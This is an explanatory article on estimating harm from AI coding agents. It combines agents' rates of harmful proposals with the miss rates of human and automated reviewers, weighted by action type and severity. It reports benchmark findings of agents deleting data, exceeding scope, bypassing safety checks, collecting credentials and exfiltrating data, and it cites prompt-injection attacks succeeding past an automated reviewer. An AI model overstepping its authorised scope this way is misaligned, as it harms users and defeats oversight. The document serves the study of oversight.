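# Combining agent error rates and reviewer miss rates by action type and severity

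## What is being combined when an agent's errors meet a reviewer?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, editing files, calling other services or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines agents in roughly this way. Some actions an agent attempts would cause damage, so in many agent products a person or an automated classifier reviews proposed actions and approves or blocks them before they are carried out.

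The damage that gets past review depends on how often the agent proposes harmful actions, how often the reviewer lets them through, and how harmful those actions are. Multiplying the averages of these three quantities can give a badly wrong estimate. Most of the available measurements come from coding agents, chiefly Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its public interface.

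### The path of one action

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to free up disk space, and the agent proposes deleting a directory. The software first checks the proposal against its permission rules, which the user or an administrator wrote in advance. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule forces a prompt to the user, and an allow rule lets the action run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, the software checks the rules in that order and applies the first match.

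If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the session's permission mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Auto mode, the default for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions, lets the agent read files and edit files inside the working directory without review, with a few exceptions. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a second model that decides in the user's place. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach.

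Codex relies more heavily on a sandbox, which OpenAI (2026) describes as a technical boundary that fixes where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network. The agent mostly works without asking inside the boundary but must request approval to cross it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, a separate reviewing agent can handle that request instead of a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The reviewer saw the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

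A harmful action can therefore take effect because nobody reviewed it or because a reviewer approved it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, found both. User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the user approved a prompt that gave too little information to judge (the two groups overlap). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. These counts can't be used to calculate a rate for either failure, because the reports leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong.

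The human reviewer is usually also the person who wants the work finished. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, count this double role among the reasons oversight is hard. Checking the finished product is a poor substitute for checking the agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of those actions may never appear in the code the agent produces, and that researchers know little about whether developers who review code carefully are equally careful about the actions they approve.

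### The quantities, and a small example

A *harmful proposal* is an action the agent tries to take that would cause harm the user did not authorise. The definition mentions authorisation because the same command can be harmless in one workflow and unacceptable in another, as Gomes and McPeak observe in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an account of the reviewer in the Cursor code editor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that tried to delete branches on the remote server after a user asked it to "clean up old branches". The same command would have been ordinary work if the user had asked the agent to delete those remote branches.

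The definition does not depend on why the agent proposed the action. The causes Anthropic lists are an overeager agent, an honest mistake, prompt injection (instructions that an outsider has planted in something the agent reads), and a model pursuing its own goals. The defence in each case is to block the action.

The *agent error rate* is the share of all the agent's proposed actions that are harmful. The *miss rate*, which statisticians call the false negative rate, is the share of those harmful actions that run despite review. A *false block* is a harmless action that the reviewer stops, and the false block rate is the share of harmless actions that are stopped.

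A reviewer's miss rate has to be read alongside its rate of blocking safe actions, since a reviewer who blocked everything would miss nothing. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) measured both by giving each dangerous task a "safe twin", in which the corresponding command does no harm. When the paper's own automated reviewer had a report of the command's effects, it blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and the corresponding command in only 1.0% of the safe twins. Without the report, it blocked 61.8% of the twins. An existing system, TS-Guard, blocked 8.8% of the dangerous commands and 8.8% of the safe ones, so its blocks on this test did not help distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones.

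*Coverage* is the share of actions that reach the reviewer, which was 7.2% in OpenAI's snapshot. A harmful proposal that doesn't reach the reviewer gets through unless a rule or the sandbox stops it. Users change coverage themselves, often by a lot. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

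Now take an agent that proposes 10,000 actions, all of which reach a reviewer. The rates are invented for the example. If 1% of the actions are harmful and the reviewer misses 14% of those, then

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.14 = 14

harmful actions run. The agent made 100 harmful proposals and the reviewer stopped 86.

Incomplete coverage quickly raises the overall miss rate. Suppose that 30 of the 100 harmful proposals match a broad allow rule and run unreviewed. The reviewer sees the other 70 and misses 14% of them (9.8 on average), so an average of 39.8 harmful proposals get through. The overall miss rate is now about 40%, although the reviewer is no worse than before. This rate depends on coverage of the *harmful* proposals, which can be far from coverage of all actions. A sandbox that leaves 93% of actions unreviewed may barely reduce coverage of harmful proposals if nearly all the dangerous actions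 have to cross its boundary. An allow rule for a general-purpose interpreter such as Python can reduce that coverage a lot, because it can let through so many different actions.

*Severity* is the size of the loss if the action runs, on a scale where twice the number means twice the loss. *Expected harm* puts everything together. For each category of action, multiply the number of harmful proposals by the miss rate and by the severity, and then add up the categories:

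expected harm = Σ (harmful proposals × miss rate × severity)

### Why an approval rate is not a miss rate

The most widely available number about human reviewers is the *approval rate*, the share of all reviewed actions, harmful or not, that the reviewer approves. It is different from all the quantities above. In its first account of auto mode, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%.

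It is tempting to conclude that users wave through 97% of dangerous commands. Anthropic did take the figure as a sign that many people click reflexively, but it also granted that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and that concession undoes the inference. Here are three imaginary reviewers of the same 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful:

| Reviewer | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Approval rate | Miss rate |
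|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | 184 | 97.2% | 0% |
| Middling | 86 | 198 | 97.2% | 14% |
| Useless | 0 | 284 | 97.2% | 100% |

All three approve 9,716 actions. Writing *h* for the harmful share of the reviewed actions, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-block rate, the relation is

approval rate = *h* × *m* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *f*)

When *h* is 1%, raising the miss rate from 0 to 100% raises the approval rate by only one percentage point. A slight change in how often reviewers reject harmless requests would hide that increase.

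An approval rate becomes informative when harmful proposals are common. If 5% of prompts were harmful and users rejected only 3% of all prompts, then even if every rejected prompt was harmful, users would still have approved two in five of the harmful ones. But calculating this minimum requires knowing what share of prompts were harmful, which can't be determined from the approval rate.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, against 3% of individual permission requests, so these users are willing to refuse an agent. But they may reject a plan because it is clumsy or irrelevant rather than dangerous, and the gap could reflect what the dialogues contain as much as how attentive users are. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, the agent may have proposed fewer objectionable actions, or the mix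 of actions that trigger a prompt may have changed.

To measure a reviewer's miss rate, someone must identify harmful actions independently of the reviewer's verdict. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the agent's output. Anthropic did something similar in a controlled study, where 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, a miss rate of 86.4%.

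### Per action, per session, per opportunity

An approval rate depends on which actions are counted in the denominator. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automated reviewer approves 99.1% of the actions that reach it, and that the "effective" approval rate is 99.93% over all actions, including those that never left the sandbox. The seven denials in their snapshot are about 1% of the 720 actions that reached the reviewer and 0.07% of all 10,000 actions.

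Published rates for agents and reviewers use three main denominators. A rate *per action* divides by individual tool calls. A rate *per session* divides by whole conversations or tasks, and usually counts a session once however many harmful actions it contains. A rate *per opportunity* divides by the occasions when the agent could have taken the harmful action, typically in purpose-built test scenarios. Rates can differ by denominator even within a single product. Gomes and McPeak say that Cursor's reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it examines, while about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

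Two rates can be multiplied when the numerator of the first counts the same thing as the denominator of the second. Harmful proposals per action, multiplied by missed proposals per harmful proposal, gives missed proposals per action. Multiplying the agent error rate by an approval rate doesn't work, because the approval rate's denominator is everything reviewed, not just harmful proposals. In the running example, it would give 97 harmful actions instead of the correct 14.

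Session rates cause a subtler problem because they also depend on how harmful proposals are spread across sessions. Suppose the 10,000 actions, including the 100 harmful proposals, are divided into 200 sessions of 50. If each action independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the expected share of sessions with at least one harmful proposal is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%. If the 100 harmful proposals instead fall in ten sessions with ten apiece, the share is 5%, even though the agent error rate is still 1%.

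The reviewer misses 14% of harmful actions, and a bad session gives the reviewer ten chances to miss one. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in a bad session is 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or about 78%. Since 5% of sessions are bad, harm gets through in 3.9% of all sessions. This is more than five times the 0.7% predicted by multiplying 5% by the 14% miss rate.

A measured rate also depends on which sessions are counted. Among sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged for review, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Because only flagged sessions were counted, neither figure can be used as the rate in ordinary use.

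Rates per opportunity are even easier to mistake for agent error rates, though they differ from them more. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and 42 of the 720 attacks (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode. An attack that the reviewer stopped was not a success, so this rate already accounts for the reviewer, and multiplying it by a miss rate would count the reviewer twice. The rate also doesn't measure how often attacks occur. An agent that met 20 such attacks in 10,000 actions would suffer one or two successful attacks, but reading 5.83% as a rate per action would give 583.

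### What a count of missed actions leaves out

Even with the right denominators, the example gives only a count of 14 harmful actions that ran, and agents' actions vary enormously in their effects. Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible, but warned that reassuring averages can obscure the riskiest deployments. Anthropic later used a severity scale for Claude Code sessions that runs from 0 (such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (such as leaking a company's entire source code).

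The 14 actions could each have overwritten a scratch file, or 13 could have done that and one could have leaked a customer database. If an overwritten file costs $10 of somebody's time and the leak costs $1 million (both figures invented), the total loss is $140 in the first case and $1,000,130 in the second, even though the agent error rate is 1% and the miss rate is 14% in both.

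## Why can two accurate averages give the wrong expected harm?

In the running example, the reviewer misses 14 of the agent's 100 harmful proposals. Multiplying 14 by the average severity of a harmful proposal can give an expected harm that is several times too high or too low, even if the miss rate and the average severity are both accurate, because the reviewer may be better or worse at catching severe actions than mild ones.

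### When the count is exact

The 100 harmful proposals fall into *action categories*, groups of actions that each have their own miss rate and severity. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, 80 are overt and recoverable, such as a command that plainly overwrites a backed-up file. Another 15 are irreversible deletions. The remaining five are quiet exfiltration, in which the agent sends private data to an outsider through a request that looks routine.

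| Category | Harmful proposals | Miss rate | Missed actions | Severity of each | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt and recoverable | 80 | 10% | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Irreversible deletion | 15 | 20% | 3 | 50 | 150 |
| Quiet exfiltration | 5 | 60% | 3 | 400 | 1,200 |
| All | 100 | 14% | 14 | 28.3 (mean) | 1,358 |

The overall miss rate is an average of the three category rates, weighted by the *mix*, which is the proportions in which the categories occur among harmful proposals:

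0.80 × 10% + 0.15 × 20% + 0.05 × 60% = 14%

Multiplying 14% by 100 harmful proposals gives 8 + 3 + 3 = 14 missed actions. This step only requires that the weights in the average match the mix of harmful proposals this agent makes. It works even if the reviewer finds some categories harder than others, or if the agent's errors and the reviewer's errors aren't independent.

Someone testing the reviewer may well weight the categories differently. With ten test actions in each category, the average measured miss rate would be (10% + 20% + 60%) / 3 = 30%, and the same multiplication would predict 30 missed actions. That is more than double the true count, even though the measured miss rate for each category is correct.

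### Tests and deployments with different mixes

Cancer screening has the same problem. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models a specialist who reads mammograms with software that marks suspicious features. Fewer than 1% of the people screened have cancer, so a trial has to include a much higher proportion of cancers to finish in a reasonable time. The trial's mix of easy and difficult cancers may also differ from the mix in the clinic.

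In a numerical example from Strigini and colleagues, the reader and the software together miss 14.3% of the easy cancers and 60.5% of the difficult ones. Their overall miss rate is 23.5% in a trial where 20% of the cancers are difficult, but 18.9% in the clinic, where only 10% are. The values are illustrative, though the researchers consider the orders of magnitude realistic.

The remedy is to keep the category miss rates and change the weights. Applying the weights 80%, 15% and 5% to the agent test above brings its 30% back to 14%. But this works only if each category's miss rate is the same in deployment as in the test. Strigini and colleagues warn that it may not be, because a large change in how common cancers are could alter how people read the images, and readers may grow complacent as they get used to the software. A reviewer's miss rate could change in similar ways if they see a harmful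 proposal every few minutes in a test but perhaps once a month at work.

A change in the mix of errors can even reverse which of two reviewers is better. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, analysed an experiment in which computer science students looked for faults planted in two simulated railway signalling programs. Twenty-seven of the students read the code and 36 ran tests on it. Some of the faults involved "subroutes", labels that encode a train's permitted path over the track. Code readers missed 70.4% of the subroute faults and testers missed 29.2%, but code readers did better on all other faults, missing 33.3% compared with 54.6% for testers.

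A quarter of the planted faults were subroute faults, so code reading had a lower overall miss rate than testing, 42.6% against 48.3%. Littlewood and colleagues then calculated the miss rates for a new program in which half the faults were subroute faults. Code reading would miss 51.9% and testing 41.9%, although each method's miss rate for each kind of fault stayed the same.

### Simpson's paradox

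The overall miss rate can also fall while the reviewer gets worse in every category. Suppose that in January an agent makes 90 overt harmful proposals and 10 quiet ones. The reviewer misses 10% of the overt proposals and 50% of the quiet ones, so it misses 9 + 5 = 14 out of 100. By June the agent makes 98 overt proposals and 2 quiet ones per hundred, and the reviewer misses 11% of the overt ones and 60% of the quiet ones. The overall miss rate has fallen from 14% to about 12%.

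Statisticians call such a reversal *Simpson's paradox*. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) describes a real example, comparing a large Chinese study from February 2020 with Italian figures from 9 March. In every age group, a smaller proportion of confirmed cases had died in Italy than in China, but the proportion across all ages was higher in Italy. This happened because the disease killed older patients more often in both countries, and most of the Italian cases were people aged 60 or older, whereas most of the Chinese cases were aged 30 to 59.

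The way to untangle the two causes is to change one at a time. von Kügelgen and colleagues ask what the fatality rate would have been if China's patients had faced Italy's age-specific rates, and separately what it would have been if China had kept its own rates but had Italy's mix of ages. The same questions can be asked of the agent and its reviewer:

| | January mix (90 overt, 10 quiet) | June mix (98 overt, 2 quiet) |
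|---|---|---|
| January reviewer | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| June reviewer | 15.9% | 12.0% |

The June reviewer misses more than the previous reviewer on either mix. The overall rate improved because the agent now makes fewer hard-to-catch proposals. Fewer harmful actions get through per hundred harmful proposals, so the 12% is correct for counting missed actions in June. But it is misleading for deciding whether to keep the new reviewer, and it will be out of date as soon as the agent's mix changes again.

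### When miss rate and severity vary together

Getting the mix right fixes the count, but the harm can still be badly wrong. Let *w* be a category's share of the harmful proposals, *m* its miss rate and *s* its severity. The true expected harm per harmful proposal is

Σ (*w* × *m* × *s*)

The shortcut uses only two averages, the mean miss rate *M* = Σ (*w* × *m*) and the mean severity *S* = Σ (*w* × *s*), and multiplies them. The difference between the shortcut and the true value is the *covariance* of miss rate and severity, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. To calculate it, take each category's distance from the mean miss rate, multiply by its distance from the mean severity, and average the products using the same weights:

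covariance = Σ *w* × (*m* − *M*) × (*s* − *S*)

Multiplying out the brackets gives

Σ (*w* × *m* × *s*) − *S* × Σ (*w* × *m*) − *M* × Σ (*w* × *s*) + *M* × *S* × Σ *w*

The second sum is *M*, the third is *S*, and the shares *w* add up to 1. The last three terms therefore come to −*MS* − *MS* + *MS*, or −*MS*, which leaves

covariance = Σ (*w* × *m* × *s*) − *M* × *S*

and, after moving *M* × *S* to the other side,

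**expected harm per harmful proposal = (mean miss rate × mean severity) + covariance**

This is an identity, so it holds for any set of categories and any reviewer. If miss rate and severity vary together within a category, the same error arises there. Multiplying both sides by the agent error rate gives the expected harm per action of any kind.

In the three-category example, the mean miss rate is 0.14 and the mean severity is 28.3, so the shortcut gives 3.96 per harmful proposal, or 396 per hundred. The covariance is

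- 0.80 × (−0.04) × (−27.3) = 0.87 from overt and recoverable actions
- 0.15 × 0.06 × 21.7 = 0.20 from irreversible deletions
- 0.05 × 0.46 × 371.7 = 8.55 from quiet exfiltration

for a total of 9.62. Adding 3.96 gives 13.58 per harmful proposal and 1,358 per hundred, which matches the table. The shortcut misses more than two thirds of the harm. Exfiltration makes up only 5% of the harmful proposals and 3 of the 14 missed actions, but it supplies 88% of the harm.

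The mean severity is 28.3 over all 100 harmful proposals, but 97 over the 14 that the reviewer missed, and 14 × 97 gives the same result as before, 1,358. An average severity taken from past incidents would therefore give the right answer if the record included every incident, but not if the reviewer then changed, because a different reviewer would let different actions through.

How much the covariance matters depends mainly on how unequal the severities are. The ratio of the true harm to the shortcut's estimate is

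1 + *r* × (spread of miss rates / *M*) × (spread of severities / *S*)

where *r* is the correlation between miss rate and severity, a number from −1 to 1, and each spread is a standard deviation. In the example, *r* is 0.99, the miss rates have a spread 0.80 times their mean, and the severities have a spread 3.08 times theirs. The ratio is about 3.4. If the three severities were 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 50 and 400, the true harm would be 23 and the shortcut would give 17.5, an error that many users could live with. The shortcut is exact if all categories have the same severity or the same miss rate, or if the two vary without any correlation.

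### Choosing between reviewers

The averages can also favour the wrong reviewer. Call the reviewer in the example A, and compare two others facing the same 100 harmful proposals:

| Reviewer | Misses overt | Misses deletions | Misses exfiltration | Mean miss rate | Harm by the shortcut | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 60% | 14% | 396 | 1,358 |
| B | 20% | 10% | 20% | 18.5% | 524 | 491 |
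| C | 15% | 12% | 4% | 14% | 396 | 182 |

Reviewer B misses more harmful actions than A, but the actions it misses cause about a third as much harm. B misses twice as many overt actions, which adds 8 to the total harm, but catches two more of the five exfiltrations on average, which removes 800. An organisation that chose its reviewer by overall miss rate would choose A, even though A's misses cause more harm.

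Reviewer C has the same mean miss rate as A, but C mostly misses mild harms. The covariance is therefore negative (−2.14 per harmful proposal), and the shortcut gives an estimate more than twice the true harm. An overestimate like this might lead someone to add a second review that isn't worth the delay, or to turn down a safe agent.

Which of these situations a real reviewer is in depends on *conspicuousness*, meaning how plainly the harm shows in what the reviewer sees. Severe actions aren't necessarily more conspicuous. A command to erase a whole database is severe and easy to recognise, so a reviewer who is good at spotting such commands may resemble C. A prompt to run an ordinary-looking script may hide something equally severe, and a reviewer who judges by the text of the command may resemble A.

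The expected harm is still very uncertain even when the mix, the severities and the mean miss rate are known. If all 14 missed actions in the example were overt and recoverable, the harm would be 14. If they included all five exfiltrations and nine of the deletions, it would be 2,450. Both extremes fit a 14% miss rate and a mean severity of 28.3. The upper figure can still be useful as a worst case because it requires no information about how the misses are distributed. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* uses a similar approach for a safety system with one software channel and one hardware channel. It derives an upper bound on the chance that both channels fail together when we know how the difficulty of demands varies for the hardware but know only the average failure probability for the software.

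### The same argument in software reliability

Researchers who study safety-critical software have long used the covariance argument. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, then taking a majority vote of the versions' outputs. If each version failed on one input in 1,000 and the failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million.

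Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate teams are not enough to justify that calculation. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ be the difficulty of an input, defined as the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Two versions written independently both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

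mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the prediction that assumes independence. The variance is the covariance of a quantity with itself, so it can't be negative, and the prediction is too optimistic unless θ is the same for practically every input. If one version fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so a second version is more likely to fail too.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each have a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. Assuming independence can cause a much larger error when failures are rare. In one of their hypothetical software examples, the average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the goal is a voting system that fails less than once in a billion.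 Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but 17 are needed when difficulty varies across inputs as it does in the example.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different development methods, so that an input may be hard for one team and easy for the other. Each input then has two difficulties, and the probability that both versions fail is the product of the mean difficulties plus their covariance. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so Littlewood and Miller concluded that the versions could in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The formula for expected harm has the same form, with the reviewer's miss rate in place of one difficulty and severity in place of the other.

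*Modelling software design diversity*, a 2001 review of both models by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, gives an artificial example with five possible inputs. A single version fails with probability 0.0058. If versions failed independently, two would fail together with probability 0.0000336, but the true probability is 0.0037, about 110 times as high. In an experiment with actual programs, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases, and the versions failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Miller did find a negative correlation in data from a different experiment, but the review calls that case rather contrived. It concludes that developers must measure the dependence between versions instead of assuming it.

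The railway experiment shows that the sign of the covariance can depend on the work under review, even when the reviewers and their methods stay the same. Each of the two programs contained eight planted faults. Littlewood and colleagues calculated the covariance between how often code readers missed a fault and how often testers missed it. It was slightly positive in one program (0.0040) and negative in the other (−0.0381). In the second program, applying both methods once would leave 17.9% of the faults undiscovered, compared with the 21.7% expected if the two methods missed faults independently. Eight faults are too few for a precise estimate, and both quantities are miss rates, so the result is not direct evidence of whether reviewers of agents miss severe actions.

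Their paper also comes close to including severity in the formula. Some faults make a program fail far more often than others, so a method that finds many faults that rarely cause failures may do little for reliability. Littlewood and colleagues therefore define two measures of a method's ineffectiveness. One is the probability of missing a randomly chosen fault. The other is a miss rate that weights each fault by its share of the program's failures. They prove that multiplying the program's original failure probability by this weighted miss rate gives its failure probability after the detected faults are fixed.

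For an agent, the corresponding weight is a category's share of the total harm proposed. The 100 harmful proposals in the example would do 2,830 units of harm if nobody reviewed them, and 1,358 units get past reviewer A. A's severity-weighted miss rate is therefore 48%, although A misses only 14% of the harmful proposals. The severity-weighted rate is 17% for B and 6% for C, so it ranks the three reviewers correctly.

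The mammogram model includes a human reader as well as software. Strigini and colleagues found that the software's average failure rate and the average effect of its failures on the reader are not enough to predict how many cancers the pair will miss. This calculation must also include a covariance term, because the pair will miss more cancers than the averages suggest if the software tends to fail on the cases where the reader depends on it most.

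This affects which improvements are worth making. In the example, cutting the software's failure rate on easy cases to a tenth lowers the overall miss rate in the clinic from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%, even though they are only a tenth of the cancers. When the software fails to mark a cancer, the reader's chance of missing it rises from 14% to 18% if the case is easy and from 40% to 90% if it is difficult.

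The model doesn't show how real readers behave, and a computer aid may make some decisions worse. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini developed a method for estimating such effects in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013) because common assessments can miss them. They applied it to a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without computer support.

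The choice of what to improve matters even more when severities are as unequal as in the agent example. If reviewer A caught every overt action, the mean miss rate would fall from 14% to 6%, but the harm would fall only from 1,358 to 1,350. If A instead reduced the miss rate for exfiltration from 60% to 40%, the mean miss rate would fall only to 13%, but the harm would fall to 958.

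## Which harmful actions do agents attempt, and how often?

The example in the last section began with a known mix of harmful proposals: 80 overt, recoverable actions, 15 irreversible deletions and 5 quiet exfiltrations. This mix is hard to establish for real agents. Researchers have published many rates for particular kinds of harmful action, but nearly all are rates per opportunity, from tests that give the agent a chance to do harm in every run.

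### Exposure and propensity

*Exposure* is how often an opportunity for a given kind of harm arises. A request to delete "the old backup" in a directory that holds three backups is one such opportunity. *Propensity* is the share of opportunities in which the agent makes the harmful proposal. If the agent makes at most one harmful proposal per opportunity, then for each category

agent error rate = exposure × propensity

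where exposure is the number of opportunities per action. The mix in the example could have arisen like this over 10,000 actions (the numbers are again invented):

| Category | Opportunities | Propensity | Harmful proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt and recoverable | 4,000 | 2% | 80 |
| Irreversible deletion | 150 | 10% | 15 |
| Quiet exfiltration | 10 | 50% | 5 |

This agent is 25 times as likely to take an opportunity for exfiltration as one for an overt error. But it proposes 16 times as many overt errors as exfiltrations, because opportunities for overt errors are 400 times as common. If all three kinds of action did equal damage, overt errors would do the most harm even after review, with 8 getting past reviewer A compared with 3 exfiltrations. Exfiltration dominates the harm in the example only because it is so severe.

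A benchmark with the same number of scenarios in each category would give rates of 2%, 10% and 50%. Anyone who mistook those rates for the mix of harmful proposals would conclude that exfiltration makes up 81% of them (50 out of 62) instead of 5%. With reviewer A's miss rates and the same severities, the expected harm per harmful proposal would then be 195 instead of 13.58.

Benchmark designers measure propensity by building an opportunity for harm into each scenario, because waiting for opportunities to arise in ordinary tasks would take far too many runs. Some also select scenarios that reveal differences between agents. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) admitted a scenario only if a scripted overeager agent would commit violations in it that a scripted cautious agent would avoid. This makes the test efficient, but the scenarios are not a sample of everyday work.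 Exposure depends on the user's files, the agent's permissions and how people phrase their requests, none of which a benchmark can supply.

### How propensity varies

How often agents attempt harmful actions depends heavily on how clearly the user identifies the target. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of coding agent and model on 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. They wrote each request in 32 versions (2,208 in all), varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether it placed the work on a contained system or a shared production one. The files and tools stayed the same, and the agents ran without approval prompts. A program compared the state of the system before and after each run.

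The program checked for two kinds of violation. An agent hits the *wrong target* when it acts on something other than the intended object. It exceeds the *scope* when it does more than the task requires, for example by using too broad a command on the right object. Depending on the combination, agents hit a wrong target in 13.1% to 31.8% of runs, exceeded the scope in 24.9% to 44.4%, and did at least one of the two in 27.0% to 46.3%. Ji and colleagues also report a higher range, 55.8% to 67.8%, which excludes runs where the agent didn't act. The lower range is the better measure of propensity, because an agent that stops to ask a question could have committed a violation and didn't.

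The agents that acted hit a wrong target 9.6% of the time when the request named its target exactly, and 75.1% of the time when the description was vaguest. Unclear wording about the action itself had a weaker effect, raising the rate from 31.9% to 50.4%. The agents acted almost as often when the stakes were higher, in 64.0% of runs on shared systems compared with 65.5% on contained ones. Only the wording of the request signalled the stakes, so a more visible warning might have worked better, but the result gives no reason to assume that agents propose fewer harmful actions where the damage would be greater.

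The benchmark uses the four levels of target precision equally often, which gives a wrong-target rate of about 37% among runs in which the agent acted. Suppose that in some workplace 90% of those runs began with an exact target and 10% with the vaguest kind. The rate would then be

0.90 × 9.6% + 0.10 × 75.1% = 16.2%

which is less than half the benchmark's figure. Nobody has published the real proportions.

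Agents also differ in how often they ask clarifying questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked one in 38.3% of runs in the OpenCode agent and 44.5% in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked one in only 1.7%. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rate of safe, correct completions (36.8%) and also the highest rate of violations (46.3%), because it acted far more often than the others. Someone who chooses an agent by the number of tasks it completes could therefore end up with the one that proposes harmful actions most often.

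Qu and colleagues studied how agents do more than the user asked when the request is harmless. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a directory of five files, including an old file with the only copy of some production credentials. Three of the four agent products they tested deleted that file. Their benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs.

Qu and colleagues found that a short statement in the request about what the user had consented to could hide overreaching. In 76 paired scenarios, removing this statement raised the share of runs in which Claude Code overreached from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The size of the effect is uncertain. In the full benchmark, where other features of the scenarios also varied, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6. When Qu and colleagues repeated one of the paired tests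 with a different random seed, the rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

The product running the model had a larger effect. Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands, which is designed to ask before continuing. OpenHands completed about as many tasks as the others, so its low rate isn't simply a result of leaving tasks unfinished.

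Yet in *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark from largely the same group, OpenHands did worst of the same four products. Its rate averaged 36.16% over five models, while the other three products averaged between 11.20% and 16.08%. With Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands had a rate of 1.1% in the first benchmark and 42.8% in the second.

The two benchmarks choose and score their scenarios differently. The later one, *SNARE*, gives more runs to the kinds of scenario that have already produced violations. This probably explains only part of the gap, since violation rates didn't rise as the runs went on. *SNARE* also adds small pressures to the requests or files, and it describes its results, including the overall rate of 19.51% in 10,000 runs, as elicitation rates, not estimates of how common the behaviour is. It counts any unrequested addition or deletion of a file as overreach, even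 one the user would have accepted, so an agent that leaves a harmless log file behind would fail. A propensity taken from either benchmark therefore also depends on its definition of a violation.

### Rates by type of action

The table gives the share of runs with a violation for ten of the first benchmark's 24 scenario types. The figures come from a repeat of the main experiment and are averages over the models tested in each product, though those for Claude Code appear to come from a single model.

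| Type of action | Scenarios | Claude Code | OpenHands | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposing personal data | 10 | 60.0% | 0.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| Changing configuration beyond the task | 20 | 45.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 42.0% |
| Bypassing a safety check | 30 | 36.7% | 3.3% | 25.6% | 35.3% |
| Collecting credentials | 30 | 26.7% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Cleaning up too much | 25 | 8.0% | 20.0% | 9.3% | 36.0% |
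| Overreaching in version control | 30 | 3.3% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 14.0% |
| Destroying data | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 12.8% |
| Exfiltrating data | 29 | 3.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Installing something persistent | 15 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gaining administrator privileges | 13 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

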